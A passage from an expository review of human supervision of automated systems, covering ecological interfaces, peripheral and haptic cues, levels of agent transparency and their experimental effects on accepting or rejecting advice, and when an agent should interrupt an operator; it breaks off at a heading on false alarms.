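The amount of training people need depends on the display. Seppelt and Lee pointed out the shapes and lines to their drivers but didn't explain which variables moved the shape or what the lines meant, and the drivers still benefited. The solution space diagram is harder to read, and everyone in the Delft experiment was already familiar with it. Some people complain that ecological interfaces are difficult. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek reply that these interfaces were never meant to be intuitive without training, because they show complicated work as it is. Using the displays may also build skill and knowledge. Borst, Visser and colleagues cite studies in which students gained both after six months with an ecological display, though those studies had limitations.

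The method also reveals little about what the automation is going to do. An abstraction hierarchy describes a process the same way whether a person or a computer controls it. When rain blocked the radar in Seppelt and Lee's simulator, the driver most needed to know that the cruise control had lost the car ahead and was about to speed up. The display showed a gray shape that had stopped moving. The text "no car detected, accelerating to 55" would have been more useful. Similarly, the solution space diagram shows whether a recommended course is safe but not why the computer chose it over other safe courses.

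Defenders can answer that a person who sees the constraints often doesn't need the computer's reasons. For example, a heading that leads into another aircraft is wrong whatever the reason for it. Designers can also add information about the automation itself. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, argues for a continuous display of the automation's purpose, how it works, and how well it is performing in the current situation.

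Ecological interfaces work best when the danger is a physical limit, such as a lack of braking power. A driverless car travelling smoothly toward the wrong address keeps a safe distance and stays within its limits the whole way. Its supervisor would see nothing wrong on a display of speeds and gaps, and would also need to see the destination to notice the error.

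## Light, touch and sound as background channels

Seppelt and Lee's triangle could help only a driver who looked down at it. A background channel is a form of push access that reaches people while they are looking at something else, through a light at the edge of vision, a vibration, a continuous sound or a force on a control.

Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* sets out three requirements that David Woods proposed for such signals. People should be able to pick up the signal while doing other tasks, get some idea of what it means, and judge it without giving it their full attention. Background signals tend to meet the first requirement much better than the second.

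### Why different channels interfere less

Few people can read two instruments at once, but most can feel a phone vibrate while reading. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory, this is because people have several limited mental resources, and two tasks interfere most when they need the same ones.

In *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers’ Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*, Figalová, Chuang and colleagues apply the theory to vision, which the theory splits into two channels. Focal vision recognizes objects and fine detail, including text. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and picks up movement and orientation. A driver reading a phone is using focal vision, so they can still notice a light around the windshield with ambient vision, which doesn't compete with the reading.

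The theory also separates words from spatial information. For a pilot who is reading a checklist, it ranks four possible signals like this:

| Signal | Channel | Form | What it shares with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode label | Focal vision | Words | Channel and form |
| Spoken message | Hearing | Words | Form |
| Colored light at the edge of vision | Ambient vision | Color or place | Neither |
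| Vibration on the wrist | Touch | Place | Neither |

A spoken explanation competes with reading even though people hear it rather than see it. Most reasons need words, so they are hard to convey through a background channel.

In the early experiments reported in *Evaluation of tactual displays for flight control*, people keeping a simulated aircraft on track made considerably larger errors with a tactile display than with a continuous visual one. But when the work involved a lot of looking around, the tactile display interfered much less with their other tasks. The larger errors seemed to come from how the tactile display coded its information, which a designer could improve.

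Less interference between tasks doesn't guarantee a quicker response. In an experiment by Latorella that Sarter describes, people were slower to start an interrupting task when it reached them through a different sense from the one they were already using. The theory predicts how much two tasks will interfere with each other, not how soon a person will turn to the new one.

### Mode changes on the flight deck

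Pilots often miss mode changes they didn't command, partly because they have to look directly at the mode labels to read them. Sarter and two students tested other channels with flight instructors on a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. The instructors' workload ranged from watching the autopilot to managing the automation. They had to detect unexpected mode changes and other events, such as nearby traffic.

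Nikolic and Sarter compared the normal labels with two cues for peripheral vision, a more conspicuous version of the labels and a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots with either cue detected more changes and responded faster, and the cues interfered with other visual tasks no more than the normal labels did. Under the heaviest workload, pilots still missed many changes.

Sklar and Sarter used a small device that vibrated against the wrist. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives the results for 21 instructors in three equal groups. Those with only visual cues noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the groups with vibration, alone or combined with visual cues, noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the device responded in about two seconds instead of five in one case, and about a second faster for most other events. They followed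 the flight path and detected traffic as well as the others did.

These pilots knew that mode changes were coming and that they had to report them, so a crew would probably notice fewer than 83 percent of them on an ordinary flight. A vibration depends less on where a pilot is looking, so its advantage might be larger in practice. But each group had only seven pilots, and some missed a vibration while using that arm for something else, such as moving the controls.

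The color of the visual cues and the side of the wrist that vibrated, inner or outer, also indicated which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. Pilots misidentified one of the 576 changes that came with peripheral visual cues and seven of the 168 that came with vibration, so color was clearer than position on the wrist, although pilots missed the visual cues more often.

### Listening to a patient

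Anesthetists already monitor patients by sound. A pulse oximeter beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch of the beep indicates how much oxygen is in the blood. An anesthetist can follow heart rate and oxygen level while looking at the patient.

Watson and Sanderson added the patient's breathing. One tone marked the breath in, and a slightly lower one marked the breath out. The pitch of the two tones showed the concentration of carbon dioxide, and their loudness rose and fell with the flow of air. In experiments published in 2004, people monitored a simulated patient while doing arithmetic. They had to touch the screen to see the vital signs, so the experiments partly compared pushed sound with a visual display that people had to pull up. With the sounds, anesthetists stayed highly accurate at monitoring the patient and did slightly better at arithmetic. Non-anesthetists tended to do better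 at one task at the expense of the other.

A later experiment at the University of Queensland made the patient's screen harder to look at by placing it behind the 40 students taking part. They had to judge a new sum every 2.5 or 5 seconds on a laptop in front of them. About once a minute, a voice asked for the current state of one vital sign. Students who had only sounds answered fastest. However, students who heard the breathing sounds were less accurate than those who relied on the screen for breathing, even when they had the screen as well. Those with both were also the slowest to answer.

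Each display group had only eight students with about an hour of training, whereas anesthetists listen to monitors for years. The results still suggest a limit on how much people can follow by ear. Students did better on heart rate and oxygen than on the three breathing measures, which shared a single pair of tones.

Sound is also hard to shut out. Sanderson (2006), in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, discusses the dangers of attentional capture, in which something draws attention whether or not it deserves it. Voluntary attention and attention drawn by a signal may also work differently in different senses, so results from lights don't necessarily apply to sounds.

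### Displaying a car's uncertainty

Automated cars can also show continuously how likely they are to need help. In an experiment by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (*Automation Transparency*), 34 drivers did a visual search task on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes. For one group, the instrument panel showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear weather to 140 in thick fog, which makes a car's sensors less reliable. The panel flashed red whenever the rate increased.

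Near the end, in the thickest fog, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane and the car asked the driver to take over, with seven seconds left before a collision. Drivers with the heartbeat swerved less sharply than the others, and at the closest point they were 2.77 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others. Drivers with the heartbeat didn't respond significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the traffic before the request. Both groups could see the fog through the windshield, but only drivers with the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened.

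Drivers had to look at the heartbeat, so it was not a true background channel. They spent 12 percent of their viewing time on it before the takeover, reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. Several disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, then compared it with a display designed for peripheral awareness. Drivers glanced at the new display less and found it less effortful, and the benefits for trust and driving remained.

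Two smaller studies helped with the choice of signals. *Evaluation of variables for the communication of uncertainties using peripheral awareness displays* (Kunze, 2018) found that people considered changes in a light's brightness, color, size, pulse rate or speed of movement a logical way to show uncertainty. Changes in pulse rate interrupted them most. For a vibrating seat, *Preliminary evaluation of variables for communicating uncertainties* (Kunze, 2018) recommended stronger vibration, or long pulses with short breaks, to signal that uncertainty has passed a threshold, but advised against using vibration to signal a decrease. A car could therefore use the seat to signal increases in uncertainty and a light to show the current level.

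Figalová and colleagues tested a light that drivers could see without looking directly at it, a strip of LEDs around the windshield of a simulator. Each of the 42 participants went through ten takeovers while doing a search task. For one group, the light changed from green to yellow, orange and red as the car became less reliable. For the other, it was green when the car was driving and red when the person was. Drivers with the reliability light took over more smoothly, with less jerk (sudden change in acceleration). Neither a questionnaire nor recordings of brain activity showed a difference in workload, though a study of this size could miss a small one.

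The light sometimes gave false alarms. It turned yellow 24 times, and ten of those (42 percent) led to a takeover. The share rose to 63 percent of the 16 times it turned orange and 83 percent of the 12 times it turned red. But every takeover request followed three seconds of yellow, three of orange and one of red, so the experiment tested a reliable seven-second warning. The failure in Kunze and colleagues' study also came when the display was at its maximum.

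Neither experiment included a car that made a mistake while its display showed low uncertainty. An uncertainty display can show only the uncertainty that the system can calculate. If a car made a mistake without detecting it, the display would show a slow heartbeat or a green light, and the supervisor might look away for longer than they would without the display.

Peripheral cues don't always help, even when they point to a real danger. In *A Second Pair of Eyes*, van Heuvelen and Bazilinskyy gave 13 people in a motorcycle simulator a helmet with lights and sounds that indicated where a hazard was. They found no significant effect on reaction times or safety margins. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit, and the cues were about traffic rather than automation.

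### A steering wheel that pulls

When an automated system moves a control that a person is holding, the person can feel what the system is doing. On many Boeing airliners, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers, so a pilot with a hand on them feels them move when it reduces power. On the Airbus A320, the levers stay still while the automation changes the thrust. Sarter notes that designers have removed some of the few tactile and peripheral cues that flight decks once had, without a thorough study of the consequences.

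In a car with haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it. In a simple version, the force the driver feels is

*T* = *K* × (*θ*ₐ − *θ*)

where *T* is the torque, *θ*ₐ is the angle the automation wants, *θ* is the actual angle of the wheel, and *K* is the stiffness, or how hard the motor pushes for each degree of disagreement. Suppose *K* is 0.2 newton-meters per degree and the automation wants to steer 10 degrees to the left. A driver who holds the wheel straight feels a pull of 2 newton-meters. A driver who relaxes feels the wheel turn until the pull disappears, and one who disagrees can push back. The information arrives through the hands that would make the correction, so the driver doesn't have to move from a display to a control.

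The pull of the steering wheel can be ambiguous. If the designer makes the wheel stiffer when the automation is more certain, a pull of 2 newton-meters could mean a 10-degree turn at a stiffness of 0.2 newton-meters per degree, or a 5-degree turn at 0.4. A crosswind or a sloping road also adds force. The driver also can't tell from the pull whether the car is avoiding a pothole or a shadow it has mistaken for one.

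Results from aircraft have been mixed. Flight envelope protection overrides inputs that would take an aircraft past its limits, and engineers have tried to let pilots feel it through the controls. A design that combined forces with vibrations gave promising but inconclusive results. Another, which used vibrations to indicate a direction, didn't improve performance at first, but pilots learned the task faster with it.

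Force feedback also requires a hand on the control. Wing's drone pilots have no joystick, so their employer would have to use another channel.

### Fading and masking

People notice changes more readily than steady signals. *Motion onset captures attention* reports that an object draws attention when it starts to move, but that people are relatively insensitive to continuing motion. A designer can therefore keep a strip of light unobtrusive by holding it steady, but someone who misses the moment it turns orange may not notice the new color afterward. Constant vibrations and hums similarly fade from awareness.

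People may also get used to the changes themselves, especially if many are false alarms. Drivers in Figalová and colleagues' study drove with the light for about 40 minutes, and those in Kunze and colleagues' study drove with the heartbeat for 20 minutes. Neither study was long enough to show whether its signal would still work after months of uneventful driving. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it.

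People can miss a cue when other signals occur at the same time. In *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task*, Lu and Sarter had 20 students monitor nine simulated drone videos while wearing a vest and belt with vibrating devices on the back. On each tactile trial, one device pulsed, and the students reported whether the pulses became stronger. They detected 85 percent of the changes when this was their only task and 96 percent when they also searched the videos for soldiers and tanks. Detection fell to 52 percent when several devices vibrated at the moment of the change and to 48 percent when all of them did.

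Flashes on the screen didn't make students miss vibrations, and vibrations didn't make them miss changes in brightness. This fits multiple-resource theory and suggests that a cue should use a sense that the surroundings don't already occupy. A vibrating seat is a poor choice on a rough road, as is a tone in a room full of alarms. In a follow-up to the cockpit studies that Sarter reports, people also detected far fewer peripheral lights against a background of moving, similarly colored instruments. Stress can also narrow the field of view, though experienced pilots seem less prone to this.

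### What to look up after the cue

A background cue can show that something has changed, and sometimes where or how much. The pilot who feels a vibration on the wrist still has to read the new mode and work out what the aircraft will do in it. The driver who sees the windshield turn red still has to find out whether the problem is fog, a slow car or a missing lane marking. More colors might not help much, since Figalová and colleagues cite an experiment in which people treated a four-level alarm as if it had only two.

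In the six-vehicle example, whether the operator can intervene in time depends heavily on what the cue leaves out. Suppose one vehicle has a fault that the operator can't see in its movements, but the vehicle's software detects it and triggers a cue immediately. If a light marks the right vehicle, the operator takes perhaps 2 seconds to turn to it and 22 seconds to ask, read, decide and act, for a total of 24 seconds, well within the 40-second window.

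If a vibration tells the operator only that one of the six vehicles has a fault, the operator has to question them one by one. Each vehicle takes 15 seconds, including the turn, and deciding and acting take another 9. Questioning two vehicles and then acting takes 39 seconds, which leaves no time for a third, so the chance of intervening in time is two in six, or 33 percent. If a display beside each vehicle already shows its problem, checking a vehicle takes 6 seconds and the operator can check five in time. With the same vibration, the chance of intervening in time is then 83 percent.

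## Always-visible displays of an agent's reasoning

In the six-vehicle example, a display that shows each vehicle's problem could also show the reasons for the vehicle's actions. The designer then has to decide how much of that reasoning to keep always visible.

### Three levels and uncertainty

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted the information an agent can display into three levels, modeled on the three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. Some later experimenters add uncertainty as a separate step.

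In this invented example, an agent recommends a drone for a search that has to begin within eight minutes.

| Level | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| 1: Actions and plans | "Plan A: send drone 2 to search the harbor." |
| 2: Reasoning | "Drone 1 is closer, but only drone 2 has a heat camera." |
| 3: Projected outcome | "Drone 2 should arrive in 6 minutes and return with 20 percent of its battery." |
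| Uncertainty | "Fog may slow the flight. Arrival could take up to 10 minutes." |

An operator who knows that drone 2's heat camera broke this morning could reject the plan after reading the second line. An operator who doesn't know about the camera might accept it after the third line and have doubts after the fourth. If the display showed only the first line, both would have to trust the agent or work out the plan themselves.

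A person can sometimes skip a level. Perceiving a situation usually comes before understanding it, but Chen and colleagues point out that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning between them.

The display can also use graphics instead of sentences. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and icon opacity shows how well each vehicle suits the task. If the closest vehicle lacks the right equipment, the operator can see at a glance why the agent passed it over.

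Chen and colleagues wanted such displays to help people accept an agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They did not expect the displays to make people trust agents more. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, trust should fall. Experimenters usually measure correct acceptance and correct rejection separately.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants acted as operators of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of the eight. Before each mission, participants received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant to the choice.

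The first display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a round chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third added uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons as well as sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The middle columns of the table use the Bhaskara (2017) figures in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The last column combines them at a ratio of five correct recommendations to three wrong ones.

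| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing the agent's reasoning improved both rates, while showing its uncertainty helped mainly when its advice was wrong. Neither significantly changed response time or self-rated workload.

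The overall benefit of uncertainty information depends on how often the agent is wrong. Here it increased the share of right decisions by about 6 percentage points. If the agent were wrong once in 20 missions and people behaved the same way, the increase would be less than 3 points. A supervisor might still want the information, because it reduced the share of wrong plans that people accepted from 33 to 19 percent, and one wrong plan can do a lot of damage.

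The experiment favored the display in one respect, because the information about the agent's reasoning was always accurate, even when the agent recommended the wrong plan. A participant who noticed a conflict between that information and an intelligence message could rely on both. An agent with a broken sensor would display false reasons with no sign that they were wrong.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a revised screen. All their participants saw the agent's reasoning, and the researchers added projected outcomes and then uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that people again did best with the fullest display and that their workload did not rise, but that this time they took longer to respond as the display grew. The new screen put most of the reasoning in a separate area below the map, so people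 may have spent some of that time looking back and forth. Bhaskara reviewed an early account of this study and noted that the account lacked the statistics to show whether the differences in accuracy were significant.

### When one more fact undoes the benefit

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which adding an extra fact to the display made it worse. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing the route, and its recommendations were not always right.

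One group saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". A second group also saw the reason, for example "Activity in area: Dense Fog". A third group saw both, plus the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, people who saw the reason alone accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either other group. The groups did not differ in how often they rejected correct ones or in how long they took to choose a route. Showing the report's age along with the reason cancelled the benefit, probably because the meaning of the age was unclear. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or spread, and participants had no rule for deciding which was more likely.

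This is weak evidence against detailed displays in general, because people could easily use an age of one hour if it appeared beside a note that fog in this area usually clears within 30 minutes. The result does show that a true and relevant fact can do harm if people can't tell how it should change their decision.

In the second experiment, the map showed possible hazards on both the original and the proposed route. Showing RoboLeader's reasons now had little effect on how readily people followed wrong advice, perhaps because they could compare the routes for themselves. Differences between people mattered more. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency toward complacency did better than the others when reasons were on the screen, but about as well as them when reasons were absent.

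### Watching a robot that doesn't ask for a decision

In all of these experiments, a recommendation signaled when a person had to decide, so they are better tests of how people judge advice than of how they notice an unannounced fault.

Selkowitz and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary supervision. Their participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The first version of the display was a panel of icons showing what the robot was doing. The second added the main reason for the robot's action (saving time, for example), the third added the predicted effect on its resources, and the fourth added its uncertainty. Each person used all four versions. The researchers paused the simulation when the robot met an obstacle and asked participants questions about it.

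People understood the robot's reasoning better and were better at foreseeing what would happen next when the panel showed predictions along with the robot's motive than when it showed the motive alone. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. The versions did not differ in workload or in how well people perceived the robot's current status. Predictions may have improved understanding of the robot's reasoning because a motive such as "save time" means more to someone who can also see what the robot expects to spend on it.

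The experiment measured understanding at moments the researchers chose. It therefore can't show whether anyone would have stopped the robot in time.

### Ship navigators and control-room operators

Most participants in these studies were students or other novices, but in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting but not mental workload. Because the navigators' task was to interpret the information, the result is better evidence about understanding than about catching a mistake while busy with something else.

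*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists this work and Skraaning and Jamieson's research on nuclear power plant control among studies of experts that generally found better performance with transparency. It also cites several reviews, including one by van de Merwe and colleagues, that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation and no increase in decision time or workload.

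Such summaries combine displays that show different information. Bhaskara compared five early studies and found that the step above basic reasoning added uncertainty in one, predicted outcomes in others, and the age of a report in Wright and colleagues' work. A review can show that displays of reasoning often help, but a designer can't use it to decide which information to add next.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

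The 2024 study also reports its own experiment, in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that would change these figures. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time.

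In half the missions, the display showed only how much importance the program gave to each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the program considered better on each factor, with bar graphs of its calculations and the conditions it had included. This fuller display contained the evidence of the program's mistakes. If the program had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph. If it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the graph showed the wrong number.

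With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones.

The word "accuracy" can hide this pattern. Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which shows how well a person tells good advice from bad:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of correct advice the person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A second measure, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], measures bias, with negative values indicating a tendency to accept advice.

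Suppose a supervisor accepts 80 percent of correct advice and 40 percent of wrong advice. With a new display, they accept 88 percent of correct advice and still accept 40 percent of wrong advice. Sensitivity (*d′*) rises from 1.10 to 1.43, but the supervisor catches no more mistakes. The bias score moves from −0.29 to −0.46, toward agreement. If the purpose of supervision is to prevent harm, the share of wrong advice rejected matters most, and *d′* can rise without any increase in that share.

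By the same calculation, the uncertainty display in Mercado and colleagues' experiment raised participants' sensitivity from about 1.57 to 2.10 and weakened their tendency to agree with the agent. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they show that a fuller display doesn't have to make people more inclined to agree.

Other experiments with similar vehicle tasks are less encouraging. Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found that transparency improved sensitivity, mainly because people accepted more good advice, but also increased their bias toward agreeing. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and had lower sensitivity.

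Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told people beforehand how reliable the program would be. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. A person who expects the agent to be right has little incentive to check its reasoning, even when it is always displayed. This is a serious limitation of such displays, since a company is unlikely to deploy an agent that is often wrong.

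### Adding a second task

A second task doesn't necessarily remove the benefits of an always-visible display. In Tatasciore and colleagues' 2023 study, participants also had to do a task without automation. The display still improved their use of advice, without significantly changing decision time or workload. Wright and colleagues' participants had to detect threats and answer messages, and in the first experiment a short reason still helped them resist wrong advice.

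It is harder to say whether a second task reduces them. Comparing separate experiments can't settle this, because their displays, advice and participants all differ. Researchers would have to give people the same display with and without the second task. The length of the reasoning could matter too. RoboLeader's reason was a few words long, whereas checking three bar graphs against a map takes sustained attention that a busy supervisor may not have.

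Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that varied the demands on people using a decision aid. One version of the aid used green, yellow and red to show the reliability of each source of information, such as an old weather report. A color takes much less time to read than a paragraph about data quality. Under high demand, performance fell less among people who had the colors than among those who used the aid without them.

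### Trust is a separate result

A display can make people trust an agent more without helping them supervise it, and the reverse can also happen.

| Study | Decisions | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Most accurate with uncertainty | Higher with uncertainty than with the plan alone |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Best with a short reason | Lowest with a short reason |
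| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | More good advice accepted, no more bad advice rejected | Higher with the fuller display |

In Wright and colleagues' experiment, the people who trusted the agent least were also the best at using it. A company that chose among the three messages by how much customers trusted the agent would therefore have rejected the most effective one.

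In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) studied people who had no decisions to make. Twenty-five employees of a car manufacturer rode in a driverless pod that circled an indoor arena. Different displays highlighted pedestrians and drew the pod's intended path. After rides with an animated view or an augmented-reality windshield, passengers trusted the pod significantly more than they had before the trial.

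The pod followed a programmed route without detecting pedestrians, and software played prepared animations at the right places. Experimenters often simulate unfinished technology this way, and it doesn't invalidate a study of passengers' preferences. But trust rose even though the display showed nothing about what the pod could perceive. Some passengers questioned whether they would want to see this information all the time, and some felt motion sick with the more engaging displays.

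### Clutter and reading time

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, argue that a system that shows everything to everyone at all times may become unusable. They suggest that people supervising many robots could see a summary of the group, or a completion bar instead of detailed actions. This would reduce clutter, but a completion bar can hide a failed step.

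Showing people more of an agent's reasoning has mostly not raised their ratings on workload questionnaires, but in some experiments it has increased their reading times. People can take longer and do no better while rating the workload the same. In a 2015 study by Wright and colleagues, people directed a team of soldiers from checkpoint to checkpoint. In one of its two experiments, they spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasons. Adding predictions to the reasons did not slow them further, but they used more fuel than with the reasons alone.

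These experiments involved one recommendation or one robot at a time. A supervisor of several agents has more to read. In the six-vehicle example, a round of checks takes 30 seconds, and an operator with a display responds in time to 90 percent of the faults it shows. If the basic display shows only half of all faults, the operator catches 45 percent of the total in time.

Showing a line of text for each vehicle explaining its reasoning, which takes one second to read, lengthens the round to 36 seconds and lowers the share of visible faults caught in time to 75 percent. To make up for this, the lines have to expose at least a fifth of the hidden faults. With three such lines per vehicle, for reasoning, projection and uncertainty, the round takes 48 seconds, and together the lines have to expose three-fifths of the hidden faults. A line worth reading for one vehicle may not be worth reading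 for six vehicles every round.

### Reasons that support the wrong advice

An agent's reasons usually come from the same data and calculations as its advice, so they tend to share its mistakes. If an agent didn't account for rain, rain won't appear among its reasons. The supervisor sees a tidy argument and may not notice the gap, because people tend to overlook what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, cited by Vicente and Rasmussen, found this in 1978 in experiments with incomplete fault diagrams.

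The students in the 2024 experiment had to notice this kind of gap. They could find it by comparing every symbol on the map with the graphs, but the display also put a green border around the vehicle that the program rated better. A student could see that the borders matched the recommendation and choose Plan A without checking any of the calculations. The faster decisions are consistent with this, although students may also have been faster because the graphs left them less arithmetic to do.

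Students agreed more often overall because they accepted more of the good advice, but they rejected bad advice about as often. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the reasons made wrong advice more convincing. The drop in rejections that Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 is stronger evidence of harm.

Supervisors can spot bad advice most easily from a displayed reason when they know something that contradicts it. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study had intelligence messages, and those in Wright and colleagues' study had reports from their commander. The operator who knows the heat camera is broken can reject the plan for the harbor search after reading one line of reasoning, but the same line might reassure an operator who doesn't know.

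### Displays designed to prompt checking

Researchers have tried several ways to make people look harder at an agent's reasons when the advice may be wrong, including displaying the agent's confidence in each recommendation. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" confident (90 percent) or "somewhat" confident (60 percent).

Confidence ratings made no difference overall. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more of the correct advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to read the detailed reasons and check whether the program had made a mistake. But the fuller display did not change how students responded to low confidence, which they seem to have treated more as a reason to disagree than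 to investigate.

In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an automated aid to deal with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some of them did the opposite of what the aid advised whenever its confidence was low.

Doing the opposite of low-confidence advice worked for the pilots because their aid was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low. With two options, the opposite choice would be right 75 percent of the time. The same strategy would have failed for the students, because their program's low-confidence advice was still right 60 percent of the time and the opposite choice would be right only 40 percent of the time. A confidence rating can improve decisions by itself if low-confidence advice is usually wrong, but if that advice is still usually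 right, people have to examine the reasons, and a rating doesn't ensure that they will.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested a more direct prompt, also in a vehicle task. Participants who trusted the program too much or too little received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. Gegoff and colleagues found that people who expect good advice don't examine it, and the prompt addresses this problem. To use it outside an experiment, a designer would need a way to tell when a person's trust is misplaced, and the supervisor would need enough time to check the display. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examined whether operators should choose how much detail they see, which would make part of the display a form of pull access.

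A designer can also display facts that don't come from the agent. Wright and colleagues did this in their second experiment by showing hazards on both routes, and concluded that such information may offset some of the harm done by ambiguous reasons. For the harbor search, the screen could show the result of each drone's last equipment test beside the agent's claim that drone 2 has a heat camera. An operator who hadn't heard that the camera was broken could then see that the claim was out of date.

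## When an agent should explain itself without being asked

A supervisor chooses when to look at a continuous display, but an agent that sends an unprompted message chooses when to interrupt, and bad timing can do harm. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their preflight checklist with new taxi instructions and a warning about possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew didn't go back to the checklist and took off with the flaps in the wrong position. They mistook the resulting trouble for windshear and crashed.

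### Weighing an alert against the interruption

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, treated the decision to send an alert as a comparison of expected gains and costs. They were designing email notifications at Microsoft, but the same calculation works for a drone with something to report. The net value of an alert is

*NEVA* = *EVTA* − *ECA*

where *EVTA* is the expected value of transmitting the alert now and *ECA* is the expected cost of alerting. The system should send the alert if the result is positive.

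People check their email now and then without a reminder, so the value of an alert is in getting them to look sooner. If each second of delay loses *k* units and the person would otherwise look in *D* seconds, an immediate alert is worth *k* × *D* units.

How much an interruption disrupts someone depends on what they are doing, which the system has to guess. It multiplies the probability of each possible state of attention by how disruptive an interruption would be in that state, then adds up the results. Horvitz and colleagues planned to estimate the probabilities from the person's calendar, the time of day, typing and mouse movements, and sounds in the office.

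Suppose a drone finds its landing spot blocked. The pilot will next check the drone in 15 seconds, and each second of delay loses 0.2 units, so an immediate alert is worth 3 units. Interrupting the pilot loses 1 unit during routine monitoring and 6 during an emergency. If the chance of an emergency is 20 percent, the expected loss from interrupting is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6, or 2 units, and the drone should send the alert. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected loss rises to 3.5 units and the drone should wait. If the pilot becomes free five seconds later, the alert will still be worth 2 units, and interrupting will lose only 1.

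Assuming that each second of delay adds the same loss suits email better than a fault with a deadline. Delaying an alert about such a fault may do no harm until too little time remains to respond, after which the alert is useless. In the six-vehicle example, an operator who sees the reason along with the alert needs 13 seconds to respond. An alert sent 25 seconds into the 40-second window would therefore work as well as an immediate one, but an alert sent at 30 seconds would be too late. An agent with an exact measure of the window could hold its message until the operator was less busy, but one that overestimated the window might wait too long.

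How much an interruption disrupts someone is hard to estimate. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) cites a survey by Rosenthal and colleagues suggesting that the disruption varies from one phone user to another. Asking people how well they handle interruptions may not help much, because in McFarlane's experiment, participants' ratings of their own skill didn't predict how well they did.

### False alarms

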